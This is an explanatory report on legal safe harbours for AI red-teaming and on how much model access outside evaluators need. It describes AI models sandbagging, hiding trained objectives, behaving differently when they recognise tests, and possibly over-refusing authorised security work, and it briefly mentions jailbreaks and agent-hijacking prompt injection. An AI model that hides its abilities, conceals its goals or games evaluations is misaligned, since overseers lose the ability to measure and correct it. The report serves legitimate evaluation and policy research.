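By November 2025, OpenAI's bug bounty rules offered safe harbour for research on "model issues" that followed its policy. Reports of jailbreaks and harmful answers earn no reward, with rare exceptions, and testers have to submit them through a separate form. The rules override any conflicting agreement, which has much the same effect as the waiver of terms in the 2024 draft. It is unclear whether the safe harbour covers research on the content of a model's answers, because OpenAI describes that content as "strictly out of scope" and tells testers to respect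 what is out of scope. The natural reading is that the content is excluded from rewards but still covered by the safe harbour, though a university lawyer might want OpenAI to confirm this in writing.

In March 2026 OpenAI began paying for some safety flaws too. These include hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent and make it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private competitions on particular dangers, such as biological risks. It may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

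Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks but does not clearly protect the people who look for them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models, though it gives an email address for reporting safety problems. The May 2026 version of its bug bounty policy also puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope. In both, Anthropic promises not to sue people who research and disclose vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", so someone who tests the model's answers is probably not covered.

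Anthropic also keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, the wording that Longpre and colleagues had rejected two years earlier. But it says it will generally presume good faith if the tester meets a list of conditions. One is that the tester's sole purpose is to find vulnerabilities and report them to Anthropic. An academic comparing several chatbots for a journal article also has another purpose. The promise covers only legal action and does not protect the tester's account.

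Both companies work more closely with testers they choose themselves. OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network and decides what work to give them, and some get only five to ten hours a year, according to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

### HackerOne's standard wording

If every developer writes its own safe harbour, researchers have to interpret each one. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced standard wording, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if third parties bring claims (HackerOne, 2026). These commitments closely follow the legal half of the 2024 draft, but the announcement doesn't mention suspended accounts.

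The new safe harbour explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures and to provoke unintended outputs. HackerOne's guide also recommends that companies protect all good-faith research by default, without requiring testers to accept special terms first, and that they not remove this protection retroactively.

HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, in every new programme, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change which systems are open to testing, so a company could display the badge while its programme covered its website but not its chatbot. Researchers need to check the list of systems as well as the badge.

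Neither HackerOne's announcement nor Johnson's report names a company that has adopted the AI safe harbour. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the AI safe harbour entry in its May 2026 bug bounty record is blank, which suggests but doesn't prove that it had not adopted the wording. OpenAI runs its bug bounty through a competitor, Bugcrowd, so it would have to copy the terms or join HackerOne.

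### Flaws that several models share

Some jailbreaks work on models from several developers. Longpre and colleagues cite two papers on attacks that transfer from one model to another. A researcher who finds such an attack has to deal with every developer affected.

When a flaw affects several developers' models, Anthropic asks researchers to report it to each developer separately, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. Suppose a jailbreak works on five models. One developer allows publication after 30 days, while another still hasn't agreed after 90. If the researcher publishes with only the first developer's permission, she exposes the second developer's users and might lose her protection under its safe harbour, so in practice the public doesn't find out until the slowest developer agrees.

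A public catalogue called CVE gives each known vulnerability in ordinary software a number, so everyone affected can refer to the same flaw. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour from its policy on assigning these numbers. Without a shared reference, two developers might not realise they had received reports of the same attack.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, calls for a more robust way for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbour.

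A company that receives a report could also pass it on. GitHub, which hosts software projects, may share the substance of a report with an affected third party, but only after notifying the researcher and getting the third party's commitment not to sue her. It reveals her identity only with her written permission. An AI developer with a similar rule could warn its competitors about a jailbreak that also works on their models without exposing the person who found it.

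### A test of medical advice

Suppose a university pharmacist asks a chatbot 500 questions about medicines. She phrases some of them to get around its usual warnings, and it recommends a dangerous dose in 40 answers. She wants to warn the public. The table shows how she would fare under the 2024 draft and under the two companies' published rules.

| | 2024 draft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
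| Does the promise not to sue cover her tests? | Yes | Yes, if she follows the rules | Probably not |
| Where does she report the answers? | To the developer | Separate form for model behaviour | Email address for model safety |
| When can she publish the details? | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | When OpenAI authorises it, which it aims to do within 90 days | For security flaws, when Anthropic confirms in writing |

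Under the draft, the pharmacist could register her study, report the 40 answers and publish after the agreed period, even if the developer disliked the publicity. If the developer suspended her account in the meantime, she could appeal and cite her registration.

OpenAI's promise covers her too, but 90 days is a target for the company, not a deadline after which she is free to publish. Its confidentiality rule covers "vulnerability details", which may include bad medical advice. She would be safer to assume that they do, because the safe harbour depends on following the policy. She might also earn a reward under the March 2026 programme if OpenAI accepts that the answers lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

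If the chatbot is Anthropic's, she can email her findings, but she probably has no protection from a lawsuit over how she obtained them. The rule about waiting for written confirmation may not apply to her either, since it concerns security vulnerabilities. She would have to rely on the ordinary terms of service and the company's goodwill. Anthropic might well be grateful for the report, but she can't be sure of that before she starts.

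### Where protection ends

A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, and many breaches of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are crimes. A declaration that research is authorised might still help the researcher, because the criminal offence also depends on a lack of authorisation. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson that the wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a test for dangerous medical advice may not count as security research.

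The chatbot developer's promise does not stop other companies from suing. If the pharmacist wrote that a drug was unsafe, its manufacturer might object. HackerOne's safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so if a hospital had built its own app on the developer's model, the pharmacist would need the hospital's permission to test the app.

A developer's safe harbour does not waive other companies' terms, and this limit matters more as AI agents act on other people's websites and software. OpenAI's safety bounty covers flaws in agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, but testers must comply with the terms of any third party involved. A researcher studying how an agent books medical appointments could have the developer's support and still breach the clinic's terms.

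A company can also change its promise. Anthropic may revise its policy at any time, although the old version still applies to vulnerabilities already disclosed. If the policy changed halfway through a year-long study, the researcher would keep the old terms only for the flaws she had reported, so she has a reason to report each one as she finds it. HackerOne's recommendation protects her better because it applies the safe harbour to the research itself rather than to the report.

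### People who falsely claim to be researchers

The main objection to these promises is that anyone caught trying to get weapon-making instructions from a chatbot could claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on the person's conduct, judged afterwards. That works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, where the developer has to act quickly. They add that the present rules discourage honest researchers from studying flaws that malicious users exploit regardless.

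Registration would partly solve the problem with accounts. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic blocked the account partly because the user had hidden their location and purpose. A registered researcher would have given both in advance, along with the name of an institution to contact. Most attackers would be unwilling to provide these details.

Developers might also worry about how much work it would take to check claims. If one in a thousand of the users Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 had claimed to be a researcher, the company would have had 11,400 claims to check, about 63 a day. It already received roughly 2,200 appeals a day. Checking a research plan takes longer than reading an ordinary appeal, but the number of claims looks manageable.

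A malicious person at a real university is harder to deal with. They could register a study of biological weapons and then ask for exactly what the form described. The developer might discover the deception later, but it couldn't take the answers back. The draft leaves some protection, because the listed commitments don't require the developer to switch off its filters, and the developer can still suspend a registered account that worries it. For the most dangerous subjects, approval in advance seems safer than an appeal afterwards.

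Stricter checks also exclude honest people. The artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, might not have qualified for an exemption under his own paper's appendix, because staff would ask whether he belonged to a recognised academic or research institution. The same test could exclude hobbyists and school students, who may also lack a lawyer or an employer to defend them. A developer could accept other evidence, such as a record of responsible reports, but attackers could build up such a record too.

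Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about its effects. OpenAI, which has offered a safe harbour for some model safety research since January 2024, could supply some of that evidence by publishing how many suspended users claimed to be researchers and how many of those claims were false.

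## When does the law itself protect good-faith testing?

A developer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. The developer's permission may help a tester if the offence is using a computer without authorisation, but it doesn't help if the offence is making or possessing something, such as an image of child abuse.

In the United States, testers rely mostly on courts and prosecutors to read older statutes narrowly, while Portugal has added an exemption for security researchers to its criminal law.

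### Computer misuse in the United States

Criminal charges and lawsuits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depend on whether someone lacked or exceeded authorisation to use a computer. Companies can usually sue only if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as exceeding authorised access. If it did, an ordinary jailbreak could be a federal crime.

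The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Six of the nine justices held that he had not broken the Act. They reasoned that people exceed their authorised access if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not if they merely have a bad reason to look at information they are entitled to see.

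A tester with a paid chatbot account is entitled to send the chatbot prompts. If she asks for bomb-making instructions to see whether the model refuses, she breaks the developer's rules about what the chatbot may be used for, much as Van Buren broke his department's rules about purpose. Her legal position is much weaker if she tricks an AI agent into opening another customer's files, because those files are off limits to her.

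The law is less clear if the developer bans her and she opens a second account, because the ban may have ended her authorisation. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can put information off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too.

In May 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues trace the policy to a history of legal threats and lawsuits against academics who studied computer security. Under the policy, breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is also not enough by itself to justify charges.

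The policy is an instruction to prosecutors, which is weaker than a legal defence. A defendant who proves a defence is acquitted, but a tester charged despite the policy could only complain to the department and could not use the policy to get the case dismissed. The department can also withdraw the policy without asking Congress. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own computer-crime laws, or companies that sue.

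### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical barriers to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, asked the Office to extend the proposed exemption to AI "trustworthiness" research in general. They feared that the security exemption would not cover, for example, someone who manipulated a model into discriminating by race. Shayne Longpre spoke in favour at a hearing in April 2024. The Justice Department's computer-crime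 section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

The organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the exemption might cover disc players and televisions with AI features. Other opponents argued that the researchers' real problem was terms of service, which the Office had no power to waive.

In October 2024, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing an exemption for AI bias research, and the Library of Congress agreed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), she accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that supporters had not met their burden of showing that section 1201 was what hindered the research.

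Her first reason was that developers control their own platforms. They can close accounts, limit use and change models without notice, and an exemption from section 1201 would not stop them. She cited Longpre and colleagues' remark that legal safe harbours do not prevent account suspensions. They had made that point to argue for technical safe harbours in addition to legal ones, but she used it as evidence that copyright law was not the main obstacle.

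Her second reason was that the researchers' methods probably did not break section 1201 in the first place. The section applies only if a technical measure "effectively controls access to a work" and someone circumvents it. She considered three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A login does control access. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban, or borrows a colleague's, still enters valid credentials. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. Hacking the login system would be a different matter.
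- **Rate limits.** These cap how many prompts a user can send in a given time. They require users to hold back, whereas an access control requires them to supply something, such as a password. Software that waits longer after each error message is trying to stay within the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to write it.
- **Guardrails.** Developers filter prompts and answers, add hidden instructions and train models to refuse. None of these requires a password or anything similar, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through. In one study the Office considered, a chatbot refused a question about malware but answered when the researchers disguised it as part of a role-play. The Office found no sign that the system processed jailbreak prompts differently from other prompts, or that they disabled anything.

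Supporters therefore did not get the exemption, but they did get a helpful interpretation of the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "good news" because it clarifies that common research techniques alone do not violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* takes a similar view, but adds that the ruling fell short of the full protection requested.

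The interpretation is weaker than an exemption because a judge could disagree with it. The Office based its interpretation on the evidence it had received, which it described as limited on some points. It found that section 1201 did not cover the use of new accounts to get around bans, but said it was not approving the practice. The same conduct could still breach a contract or, depending on how courts apply *Van Buren*, computer-misuse law.

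The Register was right that an exemption would not have kept anyone's account open. But it would have given a cautious university lawyer a binding rule to rely on.

### The next chance for an exemption

The Copyright Office invited supporters to try again if they could show that section 1201 had harmed AI research or was likely to. It also suggested that Congress might want to act. Better evidence might come from a university that cancelled a study specifically because of section 1201, or from a test that required researchers to break an access control.

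Petitions for the next rulemaking were due on August 24, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. On October 28 the Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents had contested. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the security research exemption, so it will probably continue until October 2030.

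The Office sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, including the contested medical-device exemption. The announcement names only one class, on repair, and does not indicate whether any of the others covers AI research. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents until February 22, 2027. Renewed exemptions start in October 2027, so AI researchers are unlikely to get a new one before then.

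### Portugal's exemption

Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025, added an article 8-A to the country's Cybercrime Law. Under this article, courts cannot punish certain acts that would otherwise count as crimes, such as illegal access to a system, if a researcher commits them in the public interest of cybersecurity. She must meet strict conditions:

- Her only aim is to find vulnerabilities that she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them.
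- She seeks no financial gain beyond her normal professional pay.
- She reports what she finds immediately to the system's owner and to the national cybersecurity centre.
- She does no more than she needs to find the flaw, and does not disrupt the service or damage data. The law rules out phishing, stealing passwords and installing malware.
- She obeys data-protection law, keeps any data confidential and deletes it within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

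Under Portugal's exemption, the researcher does not need the owner's consent. This is the main advantage over a company's safe harbour, since a company that dislikes the research cannot withdraw the exemption. A defendant can also rely on the exemption in court, unlike the US charging policy.

The exemption suits some AI tests better than others. Suppose a researcher finds that hidden instructions on a web page can make a company's AI agent reveal customers' addresses. That resembles an ordinary security flaw, and she could report it to the company and the national centre.

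The exemption might not cover the pharmacist who tests a chatbot's medical advice, because dangerous advice may not count as a vulnerability. She may not need it, however, because asking questions through her own account is unlikely to be illegal access. She is more likely to lose her account, which the exemption does not prevent.

### British and German plans

The UK's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and has no specific defence for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards.

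Germany's justice ministry published a more detailed draft law in November 2024. Access to a system would not count as unauthorised if the researcher intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone who could fix it or to the federal cybersecurity agency, and if the access was necessary for finding the flaw. The governing coalition collapsed days later, before parliament passed the draft. The next coalition's 2025 agreement promised legal certainty for IT security research while preventing abuse, but the agreement itself gives researchers no legal protection.

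The German draft would exclude good-faith research from the definition of the offence, while the British approach would give researchers a defence to what would otherwise be an offence. The difference could matter at trial, because the prosecution has to prove every part of the offence, but a defendant may have to produce evidence to support a defence.

### Testing for illegal images

Testing whether an image generator can produce child-abuse images raises a different problem, because a successful test creates illegal material. In the UK, making or possessing such an image is a crime even if the purpose is to improve safety. A developer testing its own model faces the same risk as an outside evaluator.

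In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models in this way. One candidate was the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child-abuse images online and works to have them removed. The amendment also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

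Unlike Portugal's exemption, this measure would protect only testers whom the government had chosen. An academic without authorisation could still be prosecuted, however careful her methods. A stricter rule makes sense here because these tests can produce the material the law is meant to suppress, whereas a security researcher can often demonstrate a flaw without harming anyone. An exemption for anyone acting in good faith would also give people who collect such images a ready excuse.

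Allowing only authorised organisations to test means that fewer people look for flaws. Those organisations may not think of every method that offenders use, and academics who discover a new one cannot safely confirm that it works. The academics could pass the idea to an authorised tester, but this would work better if authorised testers had a duty to consider such suggestions.

A copyright exemption would not have solved this problem in the United States. The Hacking Policy Council cited research on synthetic child-abuse material as an example of work that the security exemption might not cover. But a broader exemption would only have removed claims under section 1201, and the images would still have been illegal.

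### What American state laws leave out

US states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers, but they have not protected the people who test AI or use it for security work. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills in seven states. Four had become law by August 2026, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills require developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents, and some also require audits. None regulates security researchers or makes them liable, and none contains a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised research that uses a frontier model.

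Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, focuses mainly on people who use AI models to test other systems. For example, a tester hired by a hospital to look for weaknesses in its network might ask a chatbot to help interpret scan results. She has the hospital's permission, but the chatbot's developer doesn't know that.

A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". The bill does not distinguish between a criminal and a tester with a signed contract. It excludes "evaluating the foundation model" from its definition of deployment, which helps a developer that tests its own model but not a tester working for a hospital.

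California, Illinois and New York use narrower wording, which covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It doesn't cover a test that a person directs, but it might cover an automated scanner, even if the system's owner had agreed to the scan.

Connecticut's definition is the most helpful because it limits "cyberattack" to access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs a system or the integrity or availability of data. The hospital's tester has authorisation, so her work is not a cyberattack, and the developer doesn't have to treat it as one in its planning.

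This is still weaker than a safe harbour, because the developer can refuse her request or close her account. In Hohfeld's terms, the definition narrows the developer's duty to the state but gives the tester no claim against the developer. A safe harbour, as Disclose.io describes it, would forbid the developer from treating an authorised test as misuse. To work, it would also need a way to verify the hospital's permission.

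### Whether safety duties make models refuse more

Disclose.io argues that the state laws could make it harder to use AI for legitimate security work. A developer with a documented duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the Massachusetts bill would, so a handful of companies decide which requests most users can make.

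One objection is that the laws concern disasters. Michigan's bill sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California and the states with similar wording set the casualty threshold at more than 50 and use the same damage figure. No authorised test comes close to causing that much harm, and Disclose.io agrees that the bills, read literally, do not concern ordinary security research.

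It replies that developers have to manage model abilities that could in theory lead to a disaster. A model that can find a weakness in a hospital's network might also find one in a power grid. The developer sees the request long before anyone knows what damage will follow, so a precaution against the worst case may also block routine work.

Disclose.io calls this an inference, not something the laws require. It also acknowledges that developers refused requests for help with attacks before anyone drafted the bills. In its view, the laws give existing filters a legal justification and bring them to the attention of company boards.

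The argument is plausible but isn't backed by measurements. Researchers could test it by giving the same authorised security tasks to models released before and after a law took effect and counting the refusals. An increase would still be hard to attribute to the law, because developers also tighten their filters as models become more capable or after an attack. Comparing users in Connecticut with users in Michigan would reveal little, because most developers probably use the same filters in every state.

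### Comparing the protections

The table compares measures that protect or would protect testers. It leaves out Connecticut's definition, which gives testers no direct protection, and the British and German plans, which are less detailed.

| Measure | Who gains protection | From what | Main conditions | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's safe harbour | Testers who follow its policy | Lawsuits by that company, and sometimes account closure | Whatever the company sets | The company |
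| US charging policy | Good-faith security researchers | Federal computer-misuse charges | Avoid harm and use the results mainly to promote safety | The Justice Department |
| US copyright exemption | Good-faith security researchers | Claims under section 1201 | Keep within the exemption's definition of security research | The Librarian of Congress, by not renewing it |
| Portugal's article 8-A | Anyone who meets the conditions | Punishment for certain computer crimes | Report immediately, cause no harm and seek no extra profit | Portugal's lawmakers |
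| UK image-testing plan | Developers and organisations that the government authorises | Prosecution for making or possessing illegal images during tests | Obtain authorisation and follow its terms | The government |

The last column matters to a tester planning a two-year study, because a company or the Justice Department could change its policy halfway through. The copyright exemption has a fixed term, so she at least knows when it might end. Portugal's exemption is probably the most secure, because lawmakers would have to amend a statute to change it.

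The government measures leave out much of what AI evaluators do. Three of the four in the table cover security research, and the fourth covers illegal images. A researcher who studies political bias may find that none of them applies, and only the company's own safe harbour might keep her account open.

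## What can an evaluator find only with deeper access?

A safe harbour protects a tester who uses an ordinary account, but it doesn't let her see anything that other customers can't. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, asked what access outside researchers need, and proposed giving them the minimum their work requires, through controlled channels. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, then argued against companies that wanted to limit access, saying that evaluators who see only a model's answers miss too much. In 2021, for example, Google had claimed while lobbying the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

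### From answers to internals

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. When a user sends a prompt, the model turns it into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The results at each layer are called activations. The last layer produces the scores from which the model picks its next word.

An evaluator with black-box access sees only the model's text output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's numbers, such as its scores. With white-box access, she can read all the weights and activations and change them, for example by fine-tuning the model.

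Access to the scores alone can save a lot of work. Suppose a model starts its reply to a forbidden request with "Certainly" once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator would have to send the request tens of thousands of times to measure this by counting. If she can see the scores, she can work out the probability from a single attempt. She can also find the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but the result applies only to that exact wording.

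Activations can help show that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. An evaluator with black-box access can only look for signs of pandering in the model's answers. If she can also see the activations, she can check whether they differ between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If she finds no difference, the model probably can't adapt its answers to their politics. But methods for reading activations are imperfect, so she may have missed a difference.

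Researchers don't agree on where one kind of access ends and the next begins. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, classes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, calls access "grey-box" when the investigator has the system's logs and hidden instructions but not the model's internals. So a reader can't tell from the term "grey-box access" alone what an evaluator could see.

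### Information, time and three levels of access

Some problems lie in how a developer built the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found images of child abuse that others had overlooked, which they could hardly have done by prompting a finished model. Knowing how a model was built also helps evaluators decide what to test. If the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from a similar background, an evaluator can test for that group's biases.

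Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator gets. They combine the three into access levels for tests of dangerous abilities, with each level including everything in the one before. They believe these levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in an EU code of practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | What the evaluator can do |
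|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts before release, including to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | Hidden instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 | Find obvious flaws, and tell a model that can't answer from one that refuses |
| AL2 | Word scores, filter responses, fine-tuning on her own data | How the developer ran its tests; detailed settings | At least 20 | Measure abilities more precisely, bring out hidden ones and aim tests at weak safeguards |
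| AL3 | All activations and other internals; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data; full reports of internal tests | More than 20 | Look for behaviour that prompts miss, and check the developer's own results |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1, which already gives evaluators far more access than customers get, for minor updates. They suggest AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

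The three kinds of access depend on one another. An evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a long report on training data. Seeing the scores partly makes up for a lack of time, because she needs fewer prompts to get a precise result. But some flaws are very hard to find without white-box access, however much she has read about the model. One example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger, such as an unusual phrase, that makes a model misbehave.

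Developers can also give evaluators information that the evaluators have no way to check. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This assurance gave METR some context, but METR could not verify it.

### What a thousand clean tests show

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 prompts and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1000. She can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The limit is therefore the value of *p* for which:

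(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

A model that passed all 1,000 tests could still fail about 0.3 per cent of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. It might also never fail, and the tests can't distinguish between the two.

More tests lower the limit, but slowly. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, so she would need about three million clean tests to lower it to one failure in a million uses. To finish in a week, she would have to send five prompts a second, day and night, and find a way to grade all the answers.

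This calculation also assumes that her prompts are a random sample of what users will send, but attackers keep trying prompts until one works, and then share it. She can't test every possible prompt beforehand either. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that even among very short texts, there are far more possible prompts than particles in the known universe. The worst answer she obtains therefore shows only that the model can behave at least that badly.

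### Models that recognise a test

The calculation fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because a model that misbehaves only in real use could pass a million tests. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research raised this concern about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but perhaps partly because it could tell they were tests.

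A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. The researchers, most of them from AISI, split into two teams. The red team trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three always performed as well as they could, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

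The blue team had to find the sandbagging models. It first had 160 person-hours to prompt the models, read their answers and use probes, small programs that check the activations for signs of deception. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. The probes did better than reading the answers, but the odd habits triggered them too.

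The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still got only two out of five right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Training a model on a single correct answer had restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

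This result is more encouraging than the score for an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is. If she can restore the model's abilities and measure them, she doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging. To do this, she needs permission to fine-tune the model, which Charnock and colleagues include only from AL2 upwards.

The experiment is weak evidence about how much the extra access helped, because the blue team also had more time and a second look at the same models. Abilities that a model hides strategically may also be harder to restore than abilities locked behind a password.

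### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known comparison of access levels is another auditing game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective. Three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that could only send prompts failed, while access to the model's weights and training data led to success (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

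This supports the case for deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. Only one team was restricted to prompts, so its failure might also have been due to less skill or bad luck.

Sheshadri and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, ran a larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests when discussing policy, and not to admit to the behaviour. Then they gave an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, different sets of tools and let it make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

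The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 per cent of the time with the best tool, which didn't use the model's internals. With that tool, a second AI wrote many pieces of text for the model to continue, without the usual conversation format.

White-box tools helped with the models that were easiest to investigate, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made the investigator slightly less successful with the models trained most strongly against confessing. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, and the success rate across all the models fell to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

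One of the hidden behaviours was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the bias in 15 of 16 attempts with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another. None of the white-box tools helped to find it.

These results count against the claim that evaluators need white-box access, but they don't show that a customer's account is enough. An ordinary chat window doesn't let evaluators write the start of the model's answer or remove the conversation format. A developer could allow both without revealing the model's weights.

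A skilled human might also get more out of the internals than the AI investigator did. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a simple version of the text-continuation tool, it ignored the tool in two-thirds of its attempts. In another case, a white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, a topic closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator still failed to work out what was wrong. The researchers added each behaviour with a short period of training, which may make it easier to find than a fault that develops gradually.

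### Tests that alter the model

The evidence for deeper access is stronger when the evaluator wants to know the worst a model could do. Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of a small model from which they had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They compared prompts designed to recover that knowledge with tests that altered the model itself.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt. AISI then supplied private prompting methods that most of the researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 versions.

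If fine-tuning can't bring the knowledge back, an attacker's prompts probably can't either. Fine-tuning therefore gives the evaluator a cautious estimate of the danger, whereas prompts alone tend to underestimate it. But this finding comes from one family of small models, and it has exceptions, so fine-tuning doesn't always find the worst case.

A developer could fairly object that the test exaggerates the risk from a chatbot that people can reach only through a website, since those users can't alter the model. The objection is much weaker if the developer sells a fine-tuning service or publishes the weights, or if someone might steal them.

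### When more prompts can replace deeper access

Developers are more reluctant to reveal a model's internals than to allow more prompts, so it would help to know when prompts are enough for an evaluator. Goyal and colleagues studied this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many answers it received and how much of the model's internals it could see.

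In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. Seeing the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more prompts reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was large enough to use them. Unequal treatment is a property of the model's answers, so an evaluator who can collect enough answers has little need to see the internals.

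The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. When the auditor asked about one case, the developer sometimes passed on the model's answer to a different case. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many it received. It did better when it could see the scores and activations, which are harder to fake than a yes or no.

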